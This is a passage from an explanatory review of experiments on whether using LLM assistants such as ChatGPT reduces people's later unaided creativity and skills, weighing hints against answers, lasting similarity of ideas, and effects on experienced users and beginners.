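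Kumar and colleagues conclude that LLM assistance may hinder independent creativity, but their results support this only for strategies and guidance, not for ready-made ideas and answers. The results also don't establish that guidance is worse than ready-made help, because the difference between the two was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.126 for originality and p = 0.064 for puzzles).

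### Why the coaching did harm

Kumar and colleagues found no lasting benefit from the extra effort that hints require, though they had expected there might be one. Many teachers and designers assume that hints are safer than answers because a person who gets a hint still has to think. Lost practice can't easily explain the finding, because people who received puzzle answers had the least reason to practice but later did about as well as people who had solved every puzzle alone.

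Tiredness is a more plausible explanation. The guidance was much longer than an answer, and people had only one minute per puzzle to read and use it. In the first experiment, people had to apply seven unfamiliar strategies within two minutes, and they produced fewer ideas than people without help. They may have been more tired by the final round.

People may also have tried to keep using a method they had only partly learned. Those who had seen strategies were less original alone than they had been with the list, which suggests they hadn't absorbed the strategies. Their later ideas also tended to resemble their earlier ones more, though this fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). A new technique can slow people down until they have practiced it, so several weeks of training with the same strategies might have a different effect from three short rounds.

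Lower confidence may have contributed to the results of the puzzle experiment. Before and after the experiment, people estimated how creative they were compared with others. Their estimates fell in every group, but more than twice as much after guidance as after no help. People who had received guidance also found the last puzzles harder. They may have tried less because they felt less capable, or felt less capable because they were failing to find answers.

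The guidance was also a weak form of coaching because it was fixed text that couldn't respond to a person's ideas, answer questions or offer less help as the person improved. The chatbot in Maier and colleagues' experiments was closer to a coach because it asked about the person's own idea. It improved people's work while they used it, but those results don't show how people perform afterward. Kumar and colleagues' findings are therefore stronger evidence against giving people a generic list of techniques than against coaching in general.

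A short session with AI doesn't always change people's later thinking. After each 25-minute session in their advertising experiment, Fu and colleagues gave the 36 designers a test of unusual uses and a set of anagrams. Scores after the session with AI did not differ significantly from scores after the session without it. Designers who were new to generative AI showed an increase in divergent thinking compared with those who had used it before, but the sample was so small that this result is only tentative and needs testing in a larger study.

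### Five days with ChatGPT

Dependence might take longer to develop than a 12-minute session. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Qinghan Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students for a week and tested them again after a month. Every day that week, the students spent three minutes listing uses for an object and then, with no time limit, proposed new features for a product such as virtual reality glasses. The researchers randomly assigned 31 of them to use ChatGPT (GPT-4) from day 2 to day 6. Nobody had it on days 1, 7 or 30. On day 30, the students listed uses for a sponge but didn't do the product task.

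| Day | Novelty, no ChatGPT group | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, no ChatGPT group | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nobody had ChatGPT | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 30.77 | 41.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7, nobody had ChatGPT | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

These figures are for the unusual uses. The objects changed between days, so the useful comparison is between the two groups on the same day.

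The novelty score adds up the ratings of all a student's ideas, so it partly measures quantity. Ten ideas rated 2 score higher (20) than four ideas rated 4 (16). On day 6, students with ChatGPT covered about 1.6 times as many categories as the others but had 2.7 times the novelty score, so quantity probably explains some of their lead but not all of it. They also did better on nearly every rating of the product task, for which each student submitted only one solution.

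Most of this advantage disappeared on day 7. Qinghan Liu and colleagues report no differences between the groups and conclude that creativity returned to baseline, although the former ChatGPT users' product solutions were rated significantly more useful (p = 0.021) and their lead in novelty on the other task was nearly significant (p = 0.053). But one significant result among nine tests could easily be chance, and the same students had been slightly ahead on day 1. With about 30 students per group, a modest lasting benefit remains possible, but nothing suggests that five days of using ChatGPT made individual students less creative.

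The results for day 30 are inconsistent. The text reports no difference in novelty, and one table gives nearly equal scores of 2.40 and 2.56. Another table shows former ChatGPT users ahead by 3.69 points (p = 0.038), which is more than either score. The smaller numbers are probably averages per idea, while the larger difference is between sums. Using the number of categories per student as a stand-in for the number of ideas gives sums of about 2.40 × 4.27 = 10.2 and 2.56 × 5.39 = 13.8, a difference of 3.6. If so, former users listed more ideas, but their ideas were on average about as novel as everyone else's.

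### Similarity a month later

The clearest lasting difference was that former ChatGPT users gave less varied answers as a group. On day 30, the embedding similarity between answers was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 among the other students. That gap is nearly half the average gap during the period when the former users had ChatGPT. Their answers also shared more exact wording, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on embeddings.

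However, the gap in similarity grew from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30, which is odd because a fading influence should have narrowed it. The sponge used on day 30 may have prompted more common ideas than the object used on day 7, or some students may have kept using ChatGPT after the experiment. The result may also be less certain than it looks, because each student's ideas count in many pairs.

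Kumar and colleagues also found lasting similarity after people were given strategies, but not after they were given lists of ideas. Qinghan Liu and colleagues found it after students had used ChatGPT for whole tasks. De Rooij and Biskjaer's pooled results point the same way, but according to Dolan, the two researchers call the evidence preliminary. If the effect is real, people can recover their individual performance but still bring less variety to a group.

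*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a study of essay writing, makes a larger claim in its subtitle, which refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among studies limited by small samples. This limitation matters especially for a claim about accumulation, because researchers would need to show that people fall further behind the longer they have used AI. That requires testing people repeatedly without AI, and testing enough of them to measure a change in the gap.

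Longer studies of creative work have relied on weaker designs. *Pedagogical GenAI use and self-reported creative cognition in art education* surveyed design students in three waves, but it is correlational and uses students' reports about their own thinking. Students who feel less creative may turn to AI more, and these reports can't show whether students' unaided work has changed.

### Lasting gains and losses in other work

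Experiments outside creative work have found all three outcomes. Grace Liu and colleagues found harm when they gave people GPT-5 in a sidebar for solving fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the better-controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people analyzed, those who lost the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while those who never had it solved 77%. In a reading test with 168 people, those who lost the AI answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while those who never had it answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

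Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. Wu and colleagues similarly found lower motivation after people stopped using ChatGPT. But participants in Liu's study weren't paid extra for correct answers, and they were tested immediately after losing access to the AI. Some may simply have been unwilling to do work the AI had just been doing.

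In the larger fraction experiment, the loss was mainly among people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for hints may already have been more interested in learning.

Bastani and colleagues' field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students provides stronger evidence for hints. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on what people retain after using AI, reports that unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised grades in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered exam performance by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints largely avoided the loss. This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' results, but a mathematics hint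 can teach a step that students can use again in the exam, whereas words associated with *shelf* are little help with a puzzle about three different words.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for data science tasks outside their usual skills. They scored between 17 and 49 percentage points higher, depending on the task, than a control group trained to use public programming resources. Afterward, without GPT-4, they were no better at answering technical questions. The researchers compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes a person stronger only while they wear it.

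Other experiments found that some benefits lasted after people stopped using AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports modest later gains among less educated participants and no evidence of harm in either education group. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains were still present a week later. They also note that customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant was out of service. People can therefore learn from AI, but most of these tasks had correct answers or established procedures, which are easier to learn from a chatbot than originality.

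### What makes a crutch more likely

Researchers have proposed several conditions under which AI use might weaken people's own abilities. Gupta and Shabista (2026) suggest in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* that the effect grows with longer and more intense use, is stronger when AI supplies complete solutions, and is weaker in people who monitor their own development. Their paper contains no new data. The table shows how far experiments have tested these and other conditions.

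| Condition | Best evidence on later unaided work | Status for creative work |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI takes over | Strategies and guidance did harm, but ideas and answers did not | Tested, in short sessions |
| When the AI comes in | No test of unaided work afterward | Conjectured |
| Who uses it | Later gains differed by experience among patent lawyers | Conjectured; tested in other work |
| How often and for how long | No random comparison of shorter and longer use | Conjectured |
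| Whether people keep practicing alone | No random comparison of people who do and don't | Conjectured |

Gupta and Shabista predict that complete solutions do more harm than support for a person's own process. This difference in the type of support is the only condition that experiments have tested directly in creative work, but Kumar and colleagues found harm only from support for the process. Kumar's sessions lasted minutes, however, while the prediction is about years of use.

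Starting a task without AI is a sensible precaution, but it has not been shown to prevent dependence. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote their own arguments before using GPT-4 had ideas less similar to the model's, but the researchers did not test how they later performed without it. Riva and colleagues suggest, as a proposal for further testing, that people who are still building a skill make a first attempt without AI. They add that in other work this rule may only slow people down.

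Experienced users may learn more from AI support than beginners, even when beginners' assisted work improves more. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers at law firms drafted documents with or without AI. Junior lawyers' drafts improved more with AI than senior lawyers' did. On a later task without AI, the benefit of having used it was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no gain on average. An experienced lawyer can probably see why an AI draft is better and remember it, while a beginner may accept the draft without knowing what makes it good.

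Nobody has shown that the same is true of writers or designers. Two suggestions for how people can manage their own use of AI are also untested on this point. In Sun and colleagues' study, people who used metacognitive strategies gained more while assisted by AI. *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool* found that heavy use was less strongly linked to dependence among people who knew more about AI, but this result comes from a one-time survey that asked people to rate their own creativity.

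The argument about long-term use depends mostly on comparisons with older technology. Gupta and Shabista cite a three-year study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who used satellite navigation more had steeper declines in spatial memory. Participants chose how much to use it, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain the result. The evidence on calculators is more encouraging. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis found no significant loss of computational skill when teachers integrated calculators carefully into lessons, though later research linked heavy reliance on them to weaker mental arithmetic.

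Continued practice could explain the difference between these cases, since a student who uses a calculator for some exercises still does others by hand. A study of creative work could test this by giving participants AI for six months and randomly assigning half of them to do one project a week without it. If regular practice protects people's skills, that half should do better on a final unaided project. Researchers could also compare both halves with a third group that never had AI, to see whether either had fallen behind it.

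### A tool that is always at hand

It may not matter that people do worse without AI if they will almost never be without it. Few employers test whether a photographer can develop film or an architect can draw every plan by hand. Riva and colleagues describe a philosophical view, associated with Andy Clark, that people have always used outside resources to think and that these can form part of a person's mind. On this view, testing people without the chatbot may take away part of what they normally think with.

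The reply is persuasive when the skill matters only for its results and the tool is reliable. The invented example shows how reliable it needs to be. Suppose habitual users average 4.4 with AI and 3.9 without it, while people who never use it average 4.1. If *a* is the share of work for which the tool is available, the two groups do equally well when:

4.4*a* + 3.9(1 − *a*) = 4.1, so *a* = 0.4

Habitual users benefit overall if they have the tool for more than 40% of their work. If their unaided score had fallen to 3.0, they would need it for about 79%. A copywriter with a steady internet connection could easily exceed either threshold, but a student whose degree depends on supervised exams might not.

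This calculation assumes that people work just as well with the tool after their own skill declines. But they still need judgment to choose among its suggestions, notice its mistakes and decide when a piece is finished. Gupta and Shabista argue that people learn to judge ideas partly by producing them. If weaker judgment reduced the assisted score from 4.4 to 4.0, habitual users would do worse than people without AI even if the tool never failed.

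There is little evidence on whether this happens. Qinghan Liu and colleagues asked students to pick their own most creative idea from each list of uses. After five days with ChatGPT, students did this about as well as those who had never had it, which is mildly reassuring. But Wiles and colleagues found that consultants who had worked with ChatGPT became overconfident in it and were afterward worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve.

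Researchers could test the reply more directly with a different final round. After several months in which only one group used AI, they could give both groups the same tool and a new creative project. If the habitual users did worse than the control group, any loss of unaided skill would matter even to people who always have the tool; if they did as well, it would matter only when the tool was unavailable. The control group would first need some training with the tool, because its inexperience could hide the difference.

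The reply is harder to defend for beginners, who may never acquire the skill at all. Riva and colleagues distinguish this from losing an ability one already has. An experienced novelist who relies on AI for a year can compare that year's chapters with hundreds of pages written alone, but a student who has used AI for every story since childhood has no unaided work to compare and may not know what they would have done differently.
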